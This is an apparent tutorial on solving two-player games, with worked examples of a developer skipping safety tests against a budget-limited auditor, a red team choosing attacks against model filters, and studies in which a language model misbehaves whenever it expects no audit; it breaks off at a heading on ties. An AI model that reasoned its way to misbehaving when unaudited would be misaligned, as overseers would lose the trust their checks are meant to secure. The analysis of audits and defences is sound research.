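# Computing equilibria of two-player games between red teams and models, and between developers and auditors

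## What are these games, and what does it mean to solve one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on everyone's choices. The simplest useful case has two players, who each choose from a finite list of options without seeing the other's choice. Each player then receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for them. Solving such a game usually means finding an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing only their own.

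Several relationships in AI safety are games of this kind. A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks an AI model to find where it fails. It chooses among attacks while the model's developer chooses among defences. An auditor with a limited budget chooses what to inspect, and the company under inspection chooses where to cut corners. Each side's best choice depends on the other's, so a simple rule such as "always inspect the riskiest area" stops working once the other side learns of it.

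Researchers have already defined games of this kind. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) set a solver, a language model that answers questions, against an auditor that decides whether to check the answer. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) deals with machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. The model's operator chooses how strictly to carry out deletion requests, and an auditor chooses how intensively to inspect. Both choices are continuous, and the equilibrium has no closed-form solution. The classical algorithms for two-player games start from a finite list of strategies for each player, so applying them to the unlearning game would require first picking a limited number of levels for each side.

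### Two payoff tables

If each player in a two-player game has finitely many options, the payoffs can be written as two matrices of the same size, A and B, so game theorists call it a bimatrix game. One player chooses a row and the other a column. If they choose row i and column j, the row player receives aᵢⱼ from A and the column player receives bᵢⱼ from B. A single row or column is a pure strategy.

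The audit example is a small invented game. A developer is supposed to run safety tests in two areas before it releases a model. The developer can comply, skip the tests in area 1, or skip the tests in area 2. The auditor can stay away, audit area 1, or audit area 2, but lacks the resources to audit both. An audit always uncovers skipped tests in the area it covers. Each cell below lists the developer's payoff (from A) first and the auditor's (from B) second.

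| | no audit | audit 1 | audit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| comply | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| skip 1 | 2, −2 | −6, −1 | 2, −3 |
| skip 2 | 1, −4 | 1, −5 | −1, −1 |

The developer's gains and losses are relative to complying, which counts as 0. If it skips the tests in area 1, it gains 2 if the auditor doesn't notice and loses 6 if the auditor does. In area 2, it gains 1 if the auditor doesn't notice and loses 1 if the auditor does.

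Each audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 1. An undetected skip lowers it by 2 in area 1 and by 4 in area 2, because the auditor cares about the harm that untested models might do, and area 2 is more dangerous. So if the developer skips area 1 while the auditor checks area 2, the auditor's payoff is −2 − 1 = −3. If the auditor checks the area the developer skipped, its payoff is −1, since it gets no bonus for catching a skip.

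The two sides' interests conflict but are not exact opposites. For instance, auditing a compliant developer reduces the auditor's payoff by 1 without adding to the developer's. Such games are called general-sum, unlike zero-sum games, where B = −A and one side's gain is always the other's loss.

### Why no single pair of choices holds

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. In a small table, one can find best responses by eye. If the auditor stays away, the developer does best by skipping area 1, for a payoff of 2. Against a developer that skips area 1, the auditor's options give −2, −1 and −3, and the best of these is to audit area 1. The developer then switches to skipping area 2, where it earns 1 instead of −6. The auditor responds by auditing area 2, which gives it −1 rather than −4 or −5. Skipping area 1 now earns the developer 2 again,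 so it switches back, and the cycle repeats without end.

If the developer complies, the auditor prefers to save its money and stay away, and then the developer prefers to skip. In each of the three rows, then, the developer wants to switch once the auditor gives its best reply, so the audit example has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

Agarwal and colleagues find the same cycle in their game, so it does not depend on the particular numbers above. In the game's minimal form, the solver is either aligned or misaligned, and the auditor either audits or does not. They write the solver's temptation to misbehave as Ω. They assume that the solver loses more than Ω when an audit exposes misbehaviour, that the auditor gains more from a catch than it loses by auditing, and that auditing good behaviour is a waste. Under these assumptions, an unaudited solver misbehaves, misbehaviour makes auditing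 worthwhile, auditing makes the solver behave, and good behaviour makes auditing pointless. None of the four pairs of pure strategies is therefore an equilibrium.

### Mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

To get around this, we let the players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and its support is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. The vector x lists the row player's probabilities and y lists the column player's; the entries of each are nonnegative and add up to 1. When the two players randomise independently, the row player's expected payoff is xᵀAy and the column player's is xᵀBy. Each is an average of the player's table entries, weighted by their probabilities.

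A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x, y) in which each strategy is a best response to the other. The audit example has one at

x = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) for comply, skip 1, skip 2, and
y = (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) for no audit, audit 1, audit 2.

To check this, compute what each pure strategy earns against the opponent's mixture. For the developer, against y:

- comply: 0
- skip 1: 2 × 1/4 − 6 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/2 = 0
- skip 2: 1 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/4 − 1 × 1/2 = 0

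For the auditor, against x:

- no audit: 0 × 1/4 − 2 × 1/2 − 4 × 1/4 = −2
- audit 1: −1 × 1/4 − 1 × 1/2 − 5 × 1/4 = −2
- audit 2: −1 × 1/4 − 3 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/4 = −2

The developer earns 0 whatever it does, and the auditor earns −2 whatever it does. Neither can gain by changing its strategy, so their strategies form an equilibrium.

This equilibrium is a poor outcome, since the developer skips something three times out of four, and half the time a skip goes undetected. An equilibrium is only a point where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. An auditor that can announce its policy in advance and stick to it plays a different game with a different solution. Two learning systems would not necessarily reach the equilibrium, either. Agarwal and colleagues note that training generally does not settle at the mixed equilibrium of their game.

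An auditor can mix by drawing lots. A developer probably doesn't choose its behaviour that way, but we can interpret its mixed strategy x as the shares of different behaviours across many developers, or as the auditor's uncertainty about the developer it is auditing.

### The best-response condition

The calculation above rested on a fact that nearly every exact method exploits. A mixed strategy is a best response if and only if every pure strategy in its support earns the maximum payoff available against the opponent. The condition goes back to Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, and von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, proves it in one line. Let (Ay)ᵢ be the payoff of row i against y, and let u be the largest of these. Then

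xᵀAy = Σ xᵢ(Ay)ᵢ = u − Σ xᵢ(u − (Ay)ᵢ).

No term in the last sum can be negative, so the mixture's payoff is at most u. It equals u only if (Ay)ᵢ = u for every row with xᵢ > 0. The mixture's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the rows it uses, so it reaches the maximum only when each of those rows does.

Checking the condition takes one look at each row, whereas the definition of a best response compares x with infinitely many other mixtures. The condition also splits the search for an equilibrium into two steps. The first is to guess which pure strategies each side uses, and the second is to calculate their probabilities. All the strategies in the developer's support must earn the same amount, which gives linear equations for the auditor's probabilities. The auditor's support gives equations for the developer's probabilities in the same way.

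Suppose both sides of the audit example use everything. Compliance earns 0, so both skips must earn 0 as well:

2y₁ − 6y₂ + 2y₃ = 0,
y₁ + y₂ − y₃ = 0,
y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 1.

The last two equations give y₃ = 1/2, and the first then gives y₂ = 1/4 and y₁ = 1/4. Setting the payoffs for the auditor's three columns equal determines x in the same way.

Suppose we guess that, in equilibrium, the developer always skips one area or the other and the auditor always audits one or the other. The two skips have equal payoffs only if the auditor audits area 1 with probability 3/10 and area 2 with probability 7/10. Both skips then earn −0.4, but compliance earns 0, so the developer would rather comply and the guess is wrong. Compliance is part of the equilibrium even though it is not a best response to any of the auditor's three pure strategies, because it can be a best response when the auditor randomizes.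 Other guesses fail because the equations have no solution with probabilities between 0 and 1. For example, if the developer uses both skips and the auditor chooses only between no audit and audit 2, equal payoffs would require probabilities of 3/2 and −1/2.

In these equations, each player's payoffs determine the other player's mixture. Suppose the penalty for a detected skip in area 1 rises, so that the developer's payoff there falls from −6 to −14. The same calculation now gives y = (3/8, 1/8, 1/2), while x does not change. The auditor checks area 1 half as often, and the developer skips as often as before. The formulas of Agarwal and colleagues have the same structure. In their equilibrium, the auditor checks with probability Ω divided by the difference between the solver's reward and its punishment, so heavier punishment means less checking. The solver's probability of good behaviour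 depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs.

### Existence, multiplicity and degenerate cases

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. This result, known as Nash's existence theorem, guarantees that the audit example has a mixed equilibrium, but it does not provide an efficient method for finding equilibria.

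A game may also have more than one equilibrium. Von Stengel works through a game with three rows and two columns that has three equilibria. The row player earns 3 in two of them and 4 in the other, while the column player's payoffs are 3, 8/3 and 12/5. "Solving the game" can therefore mean finding any one equilibrium, all of them, or the best one by some standard, and these are different computational problems. An analyst who reports a single equilibrium of a general-sum game should say whether there are others.

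Many algorithms are simplest on nondegenerate games. A game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than the size of its support. A pure strategy can therefore have only one pure best response, a mixture of two pure strategies at most two, and so on. The audit example is nondegenerate because each pure strategy has a single best response, and the only mixtures that make all three of the opponent's options equally good are the two found above, which use all three pure strategies. If skipping area 2 unnoticed also saved the developer 2, the game would be degenerate, because "no audit" would then have two best responses.

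In any equilibrium of a nondegenerate game, the two players' supports have equal size, so we only have to guess pairs of supports of the same size. The developer plays only best responses to the auditor's strategy, and nondegeneracy means there are no more of these than there are strategies in the auditor's support. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that the auditor's support is no larger than the developer's. Exact ties, which can make a game degenerate, are unusual when payoffs are measured but common when an analyst fills in the table with round numbers.

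### Almost an equilibrium

An approximate equilibrium is often enough, so it is useful to measure how close a pair of strategies (x, y) is to an equilibrium. A player's regret is the amount it could gain by switching to a best response. For the row player this is the largest entry of Ay minus xᵀAy, and for the column player it is the largest entry of Bᵀx minus xᵀBy. The exploitability of (x, y) is the larger of the two regrets, which *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) calls the maximum regret. It is zero exactly when (x, y) is an equilibrium. When all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is a pair whose exploitability is at most ε.

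Adding a constant to a player's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change its best responses, so the rescaling is harmless. In the audit example, the developer's payoffs run from −6 to 2, so adding 6 and dividing by 8 makes them run from 0 to 1. The auditor's run from −5 to 0, so adding 5 and dividing by 5 does the same.

Suppose both sides pick each option with probability 1/3. The developer earns −1/9 on average and could earn 1/3 by always skipping area 2, a regret of 4/9, or about 0.056 after rescaling. The auditor earns −2 and could earn −5/3 by always auditing area 2, a regret of 1/3, or about 0.067. These strategies are therefore a 0.067-approximate equilibrium, even though the developer skips area 1 a third of the time instead of half. A small ε limits how much either player could gain by switching, but it does not ensure that the strategies resemble those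 of an exact equilibrium.

With a larger ε, less stable pairs of strategies count as approximate equilibria. If the developer complies and the auditor stays away, the auditor has no regret and the developer could gain 2, which is 0.25 on the common scale. This pair is therefore a 0.25-approximate equilibrium, even though the developer would abandon it at once. Whether a given ε is small enough depends on its size in the original units. For the auditor here, 0.1 on the common scale is half the cost of an audit.

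### How large is a game?

The audit example, with three strategies on each side, is small enough to solve by hand. Nash also solved a simplified three-player poker game by hand, and observed that the work grows rapidly with the complexity of the game, so much larger games might be feasible only with approximate computation. The algorithms for these games differ mainly in how fast the work grows with the size of the game, which is usually measured by n, the number of pure strategies per player.

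The number of pure strategies can be far larger than the situation suggests, because a pure strategy is a complete plan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor can inspect 8 of a firm's 20 controls and detects a deficiency in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching any given deficiency is then 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32. If the controls are interchangeable, only the number of deficient ones matters, and the game is small. If they differ in importance, as test areas 1 and 2 do, the auditor has 125,970 possible sets of eight controls to inspect, and the firm has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sets to neglect. Each payoff table would then have about 130 billion entries.

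The number of possible plans grows even faster when plans can react to events. In *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, von Stengel (2002) explains that in a game with several moves, a pure strategy fixes a move for every situation in which the player might have to act, and the number of such strategies is in general exponential in the size of the game. If a red team has four turns with a model and five attack techniques to choose from at each turn, there are 5⁴ = 625 fixed sequences of attacks. But a sensible red team reacts to the model's replies. If it sorts each reply into refusal or partial compliance, it may face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different situations over the four turns, which gives 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, full attack policies.

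Computer scientists classify algorithms by how the number of steps grows with n. Growth is polynomial if it is bounded by a fixed power such as n³, and exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. Quasi-polynomial growth lies in between, with an exponent that grows only as fast as a logarithm of n or a fixed power of that logarithm, as in n^(log n). This class matters for equilibria because it includes a well-known method for finding ε-approximate ones. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) cites the method's running time as n^(O(log n/ε²)), where the O hides a constant factor.

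| n | n³ | n^(log₂ n) | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | about 2,100 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 1 million | about 2 × 10¹³ | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | about 8 × 10²⁹ | about 10³⁰¹ |

With ten strategies, the three step counts differ little. With a hundred, a computer that performs a billion steps per second would take a millisecond to finish the polynomial count, between five and six hours to finish the quasi-polynomial one, and around 40 trillion years to finish the exponential one.

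A polynomial algorithm can still be too slow when n is large. With 20 separate controls, the firm's n is about a million, and n³ steps at the same speed would take more than 36 years.

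## When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, how is the game solved?

One payoff table describes a zero-sum game, because whatever one player gains the other loses. Such games are much easier to solve than general ones. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds an exact equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the table.

The filter example is a zero-sum game between a developer who defends a model and a red team that attacks it. For each request, the defender runs one of two filters, D1 or D2, and the attacker uses one of two techniques, T1 or T2. The table gives the probability that the attack succeeds, which the attacker wants to raise and the defender wants to lower.

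| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the defender always runs D1, an attacker who learns this will use T2 and succeed 60% of the time. If the defender always runs D2, the attacker will use T1 and succeed 50% of the time. The best single filter is therefore D2, which limits the attacker's success rate to 50%.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose the defender draws a filter at random for each request, and the attacker knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If D1 has probability p, then T1 succeeds with probability 0.5 − 0.4p and T2 with probability 0.2 + 0.4p. The attacker will choose the attack with the higher success rate. Raising p lowers the success rate of T1 and raises that of T2, so the defender does best where the two rates are equal, at p = 3/8. Both attacks then succeed 35% of the time.

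If the attacker goes first and announces that it will use T1 with probability q, D1 lets through a share 0.6 − 0.5q of the attacks and D2 lets through 0.2 + 0.3q. These shares are equal at q = 1/2, where the success rate is again 0.35.

Without randomisation the order matters a great deal: the success rate is 0.5 if the defender has to reveal its choice first and 0.2 if the attacker does. With randomisation the order makes no difference. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every finite payoff table S:

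minₓ maxᵧ xᵀSy = maxᵧ minₓ xᵀSy.

This is the minimax theorem, where x is the defender's mixed strategy and y is the attacker's. Both sides of the equation equal the value of the game.

The defender's optimal strategy keeps the success rate at or below the value, and the attacker's keeps it at or above. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so any pair of optimal strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, also proves the converse, that every equilibrium of a zero-sum game is such a pair. All equilibria therefore give the same payoffs, so an analyst needs to find only one to know the defender's equilibrium payoff.

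### One program for both players

A linear program minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. The defender's problem has a maximum inside a minimum, so it doesn't look like one at first. But once x is fixed, some single attack is a best response, so the defender only has to limit the success rate of each listed attack. Writing w for that limit gives

minimise w subject to
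0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ w,
0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ ≤ w,
x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0.

There is one inequality per attack and one probability per filter. The solution is x = (3/8, 5/8) and w = 0.35.

How could the defender be sure that no other mixture does better? Multiply the two inequalities by nonnegative weights y₁ and y₂ that add up to 1, and add them together. After rearranging, this gives

w ≥ x₁(0.1y₁ + 0.6y₂) + x₂(0.5y₁ + 0.2y₂).

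With both weights at 1/2, each bracket equals 0.35, so w is at least 0.35 for every x. Other weights also give valid lower bounds, but weaker ones. The highest bound comes from the weights that make the smaller of the two brackets as large as possible. Finding them is another linear program, the dual of the original. It is also the attacker's problem, since the brackets are the success rates of the mixture y against D1 and D2, so the weights that prove the defender's strategy optimal are the attacker's optimal probabilities.

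The strong duality theorem of linear programming states that, when both programs have feasible solutions, the best lower bound equals the minimum. This proves the minimax theorem and explains why one run of a solver is enough. As von Stengel notes in his survey, standard methods such as Dantzig's simplex algorithm usually compute the dual solution along with the original one, because the dual solution proves that the original is optimal.

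If every entry in the table is positive, dividing each inequality by w gives a shorter linear program, as von Stengel (2022) shows in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*. With aᵢ = xᵢ/w, the defender maximises a₁ + a₂ subject to 0.1a₁ + 0.5a₂ ≤ 1 and 0.6a₁ + 0.2a₂ ≤ 1. The solution is a = (15/14, 25/14), whose entries sum to 20/7. The value of the game is the reciprocal, 7/20 = 0.35, and multiplying a by it gives back x = (3/8, 5/8). If a table has negative entries, adding a large enough constant to every entry makes them all positive. This raises the value by that constant and does not change the optimal strategies.

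### How hard is it?

Linear programs have polynomial-time algorithms, so zero-sum games do too. A much faster algorithm just for games probably doesn't exist, because a method for solving zero-sum games can also solve any linear program.

Proving that linear programs can be reduced to zero-sum games is harder than proving the reverse. Von Neumann conjectured the equivalence in a conversation with George Dantzig in October 1947. In 1951 Dantzig published a construction that turns a linear program and its dual into a game whose optimal strategy has one probability for each variable of the two programs, plus one extra probability t. If t is positive, dividing the other probabilities by t gives optimal solutions to both programs. Dantzig pointed out that if t is zero, the strategy may give no information about the programs.

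*On the equivalence of semidefinite programming and zero-sum semidefinite games* (2026) shows that the failure can occur with only two variables. One of the example's two programs minimizes x₁ subject to x₁ + x₂ being at least 1 and neither variable being negative. The minimum is 0, but Dantzig's game has an optimal strategy that puts all its probability on x₂ and leaves t at zero.

*The Equivalence of Linear Programs and Zero-Sum Games* (Adler, 2010; journal version 2013) closed the gap. One of its constructions adds an upper limit on the sum of the variables, which forces t to be positive, and sets the limit high enough that no solvable problem becomes unsolvable. Earlier proofs had typically covered the missing case with Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. Adler objects that strong duality follows directly from this lemma, so using the lemma to prove duality through games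 was nearly a tautology.

Solving zero-sum games is also P-hard, which means that any problem solvable in polynomial time can be converted into one of these games with little computation. Computer scientists conjecture that P-hard problems are inherently sequential, meaning that even a very large number of processors running in parallel couldn't speed them up dramatically. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, show that nondegenerate games are still P-hard to solve. They encode a logic circuit as a payoff table so that the game's value is positive exactly when the circuit outputs "true".

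### Learning the equilibrium by playing

A linear program needs the whole table at once, and the algorithms that solve it don't resemble how people make decisions in games. Learning methods let the two sides play repeatedly and adjust. The oldest is fictitious play, which G. W. Brown proposed in 1949. In each round, each player chooses a best response to the mixed strategy given by the frequencies of the opponent's past choices.

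Suppose the filter example starts with D2 against T1. In round 2, the defender has seen only T1 and switches to D1, while the attacker has seen only D2 and stays with T1. By round 3, the attacker has seen each filter once, so it estimates a 30% chance of success for T1 and 40% for T2, and switches to T2. The defender has still seen only T1 and uses D1 again. After three rounds, the defender has used D1 two thirds of the time, and the best attack against that mixture succeeds with probability 0.467. The attacker has used T1 two thirds of the time, and the best filter against that mixture lets attacks through with probability 0.267. The value of the game must lie between these two probabilities. Their difference, 0.2, is the duality gap, which equals the sum of the two players' regrets. The players can compute this gap without knowing the solution, so they can use it to decide when to stop.

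Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in every zero-sum game. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/2), so that halving it takes four times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it depended on breaking ties between equally good responses in the most harmful way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a 10-by-10 game that has no ties after the first round and whose gap still shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3).

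*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the gap after t rounds shrinks as t^(−1/k). At k = 8, each player has 76 strategies, and halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds.

Fictitious play gives no probability to a strategy that looks even slightly worse than the best. Multiplicative weights, in the version called Hedge, still gives such a strategy some probability. Each player assigns every pure strategy a weight, starting at 1, and plays it with probability proportional to that weight. After each round, the player multiplies each weight by e^(ηr), where r is what that strategy would have earned in the round and η sets how fast the player adapts.

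With a suitable η, each player's average regret falls towards zero whatever the opponent does. Let r̄ be the attacker's average success rate over all rounds. Suppose the best single attack in hindsight would have averaged r̄ + a, and the best single filter would have held the average to r̄ − d, so a and d are the two players' average regrets. Then r̄ + a is also the success rate of the best attack against the defender's average mixture, and r̄ − d is the success rate of the attacker's average mixture against the best filter. The duality gap of the average strategies is therefore a + d, so they are close to an equilibrium when both regrets are small. This guarantee covers only the averages, and the strategies in the final round may be far from equilibrium.

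To reach accuracy ε with n strategies, multiplicative weights needs on the order of log n/ε² rounds. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 69,000 rounds for a thousand strategies at accuracy 0.01, and only twice as many for a million. Each round still requires computing the expected payoff of every strategy, which in general means a pass through the payoff table.

Optimistic versions of the method use the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones, which reduces the number of rounds to order (log n)/ε. Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, proves that when both players have n strategies, no deterministic learning method can guarantee more than a constant-factor improvement on this for its average strategies. Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products*, give an algorithm that tests only about 1/ε^(8/9)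 pairs of mixtures. Tsuchiya's limit doesn't apply because the algorithm can test any pair and only its final answer has to be right. They don't claim a shorter running time.

| Method | Rounds for accuracy ε | At ε = 0.01, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, on the games of Abernethy and colleagues | 1/ε^k | 10¹⁶ for k = 8 |
| Multiplicative weights | log n/ε² | 10,000 |
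| Optimistic Hedge | log n/ε | 100 |
| Algorithm of Karmarkar and colleagues | 1/ε^(8/9), times logarithmic factors | about 60 |

### Can an AI help only the defender?

Mattsson and colleagues use zero-sum games to study a familiar problem with chatbots. When they asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, it refused. When they claimed to be the target and asked what to watch out for, it listed patterns of behaviour that a malicious user could copy. Perhaps a more capable AI could find advice that helps the target and is useless to the aggressor. Mattsson and colleagues ask whether anything fundamental prevents this.

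In the model, a defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game, and an AI gives advice. Both players know the payoff table, but their computing power is limited. They can solve problems in the class DET, which are those that reduce to computing the determinant of an integer matrix. The class includes systems of linear equations with a single solution, and parallel computers handle such problems well. The players can't necessarily solve everything in P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms. The AI has no such limits.

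Lemma 1 of the paper states that in nondegenerate zero-sum games, computing an optimal strategy from scratch is P-hard, but computing it from the other side's optimal strategy is in DET. The hard part in a large game is working out which strategies belong in the supports. The other side's optimal strategy identifies them, leaving only linear equations to solve. In the filter example, suppose the attacker learns that the defender should run D1 with probability 3/8. Both attacks then succeed 35% of the time, so both belong in the attacker's support. The defender uses both filters, so the attacker's probabilities must make them equally good, which means 0.1y₁ + 0.6y₂ = 0.5y₁ + 0.2y₂. Since y₁ + y₂ = 1, each probability is 1/2.

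The paper's main theorem follows almost at once. Assume that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, and everything in DET. Then these conditions can't all hold:

- In every game, the advice enables the defender to compute an optimal strategy (maximal helpfulness).
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't compute an optimal strategy (non-maximal harmfulness).
- The attacker sees the same advice as the defender, along with everything needed to interpret it (no situational awareness).

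If public advice lets the defender find its strategy, the attacker can find that strategy too and then solve for its own. Any two of the conditions can hold together, as long as the attacker can't solve every game unaided. The AI can advise only the defender, advise everyone, or give no advice.

The proviso matters because if DET equaled P, the attacker would never need advice, and we would learn nothing about the attacker from the theorem. The result also assumes that the defender has no secret key that only it could use to read the advice. The particular complexity classes matter less. In another of the paper's examples, a defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets. The attacker's best mixture depends on whether an exactly equal split exists, which is an NP-complete question, and the defender's optimal strategy reveals the answer.

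The theorem's notion of harm is rather weak, though. In the filter example, a defender who follows the advice holds the attacker's success rate to 0.35, the value of the game, no matter what the attacker knows. The leak does give the attacker a strategy that secures 0.35 against any defender. The hardness result is also limited to exact strategies. Multiplicative weights reaches a fixed accuracy in a number of rounds that grows only with log n, and many processors can share the work of each round, so an attacker may well find a nearly optimal strategy without any advice.

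Mattsson and colleagues also consider players who lack information rather than computing power. In one game, two players each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if both find it. The defender's expected share rises from 1/2 to 3/4 if the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, but stays at 1/2 if it tells both players. In another game, the defender's payoff stays at 1/2 if the AI reveals everything, but rises to 3/4 if it publicly reveals only the facts that favour the defender. Public advice can therefore help one side alone if the AI chooses carefully what to disclose.

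Outside zero-sum games, an AI whose goal is to help can do harm. In one example, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who can't tell which it is makes a minor attack, giving the defender a payoff of 2. An AI that can prove the defender's strength will do so whenever the defender is strong. The attacker then treats silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, and the defender's expected payoff falls to −3.5. The AI would do better to promise never to speak, but it can't make that promise credible.

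The most direct way around the theorem is to stop giving public advice, as developers already do when they restrict new models to vetted users. An AI could also ask questions that a real target could answer more easily than an impostor, although an attacker may be willing to make the effort to pretend.

### When interests are not exactly opposed

Mattsson and colleagues assume zero-sum games because helpfulness and harmfulness are easy to define in them. They don't think most real interactions are zero-sum, and those in safety work usually aren't. A developer wants its model to be useful as well as secure, and an auditor has to spend resources on each check.

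Some of these departures still let us solve the game with the same method. Suppose D1 also blocks legitimate requests, which the defender counts as a loss of 0.1 whenever it runs that filter. The attacker gains nothing from this, so the game is no longer zero-sum. But we can add 0.1 to both entries in D1's row and solve the game as if it were. We are then treating the 0.1 as a gain for the attacker, which doesn't affect the attacker's decisions because it has no control over the filter. The defender still runs D1 with probability 3/8, while the attacker now uses T1 with probability 5/8. The defender's expected loss is 0.3875, of which 0.35 comes from attacks and 0.0375 from blocking legitimate requests.

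The trick fails when the two sides weigh the same event differently. In the audit example, getting caught in area 1 rather than getting away with it lowers the developer's payoff by 8 and spares the auditor a harm of 2. In area 2, it lowers the developer's payoff by 2 and spares the auditor a harm of 4, so no rescaling can make one side's payoff table the exact opposite of the other's.

An auditor could still treat the developer as purely hostile and solve a linear program on its own payoffs. The resulting policy audits area 1 with probability 1/3 and area 2 with probability 2/3, which guarantees the auditor at least −7/3 but requires an audit every time. The actual developer would respond by complying, since skipping area 1 would earn it −2/3 and skipping area 2 −1/3, and the auditor would then prefer not to audit. The policy is therefore safe for the auditor, but it isn't part of an equilibrium.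 Fictitious play isn't a reliable substitute either. Roughgarden recounts that in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a three-by-three general-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in which it never converges.

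## How does support enumeration find every equilibrium, and how fast does its cost grow?

Nobody knows how to turn every general-sum game into a single linear program of reasonable size. But a general-sum game is easy to solve once we know which pure strategies each side plays with positive probability. Support enumeration tries every combination of these sets, and in a nondegenerate game it finds every equilibrium. Dickhaut and Kaplan published a program that works this way in 1991.

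As von Stengel sets it out, the method for a game with n strategies per player is:

1. Pick a size k between 1 and n, then k rows and k columns to serve as the two supports.
2. Find probabilities for the chosen columns that give every chosen row the same payoff u, and probabilities for the chosen rows that give every chosen column the same payoff v. Each task is a system of k + 1 linear equations with k + 1 unknowns.
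3. Reject the pair if either system has no solution or if any probability is negative.
4. Compute what the strategies outside the supports would earn. Reject the pair if any row earns more than u or any column more than v.
5. Otherwise record an equilibrium. In either case, go on to the next pair.

Any pair of strategies that passes step 4 is an equilibrium, by the best-response condition. The method needs to check only pairs of supports of equal size because every equilibrium of a nondegenerate game has such a pair.

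### The audit example, pair by pair

The audit example has 19 pairs of equal-sized supports: nine with one strategy per side, nine with two, and one with all three. The first nine fail at step 4, since the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The next nine fail for various reasons:

| Developer uses | Auditor uses | Why the pair fails |
|---|---|---|
| comply, skip 1 | no audit, audit 1 | the developer would earn 0, but skip 2 earns 1 |
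| comply, skip 1 | no audit, audit 2 | no solution: skip 1 always earns 2, comply always 0 |
| comply, skip 1 | audit 1, audit 2 | skip 1 gets probability 0, and the auditor then prefers no audit |
| comply, skip 2 | no audit, audit 1 | no solution: skip 2 always earns 1, comply always 0 |
| comply, skip 2 | no audit, audit 2 | the developer would earn 0, but skip 1 earns 2 |
| comply, skip 2 | audit 1, audit 2 | skip 2 gets probability 0, and the auditor then prefers no audit |
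| skip 1, skip 2 | no audit, audit 1 | the auditor would earn −3, but audit 2 earns −2 |
| skip 1, skip 2 | no audit, audit 2 | the auditor's probabilities would be 3/2 and −1/2 |
| skip 1, skip 2 | audit 1, audit 2 | the developer would earn −0.4, but comply earns 0 |

In four of these cases the equations have valid solutions, and only the check on strategies outside the support rules them out. In the seventh row, for example, the auditor is indifferent between staying away and auditing area 1 if the developer skips each area half the time, because both choices then give it −3. But auditing area 2 would give it −1.5 − 0.5 = −2, so it would switch to that.

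The one remaining pair is the one in which both players use all their strategies. It passes every check and gives the equilibrium we already knew, and because we have now checked every pair, we also know there are no others.

### Counting the pairs

With n strategies per player, there are C(n,k) ways to choose k of the n rows and equally many ways to choose k of the n columns, so there are C(n,k)² pairs of supports of size k.

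We can count the pairs of equal-sized supports by marking the rows inside the row player's support and the columns *outside* the column player's support. If both supports have size k, this marks k + (n − k) = n of the 2n strategies. Every choice of n strategies corresponds to exactly one such pair, so there are C(2n,n) pairs, or C(2n,n) − 1 after we discard the pair of empty supports.

| n | Support pairs | Time at a million pairs per second |
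|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | under a millisecond |
| 10 | 184,755 | 0.2 seconds |
| 20 | about 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 38 hours |
| 30 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | about 3,700 years |

For large n the count is close to 4ⁿ/√(πn), so each extra strategy per player nearly quadruples the work. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about five more strategies per player in the same time.

Support enumeration is faster when one side has few options. A game with m rows and n columns has C(m+n,n) − 1 pairs, which is polynomial in m for fixed n. If a red team has 1,000 attacks and the developer has three defences, there are about 168 million pairs, which the same computer would check in under three minutes.

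### What goes wrong with ties
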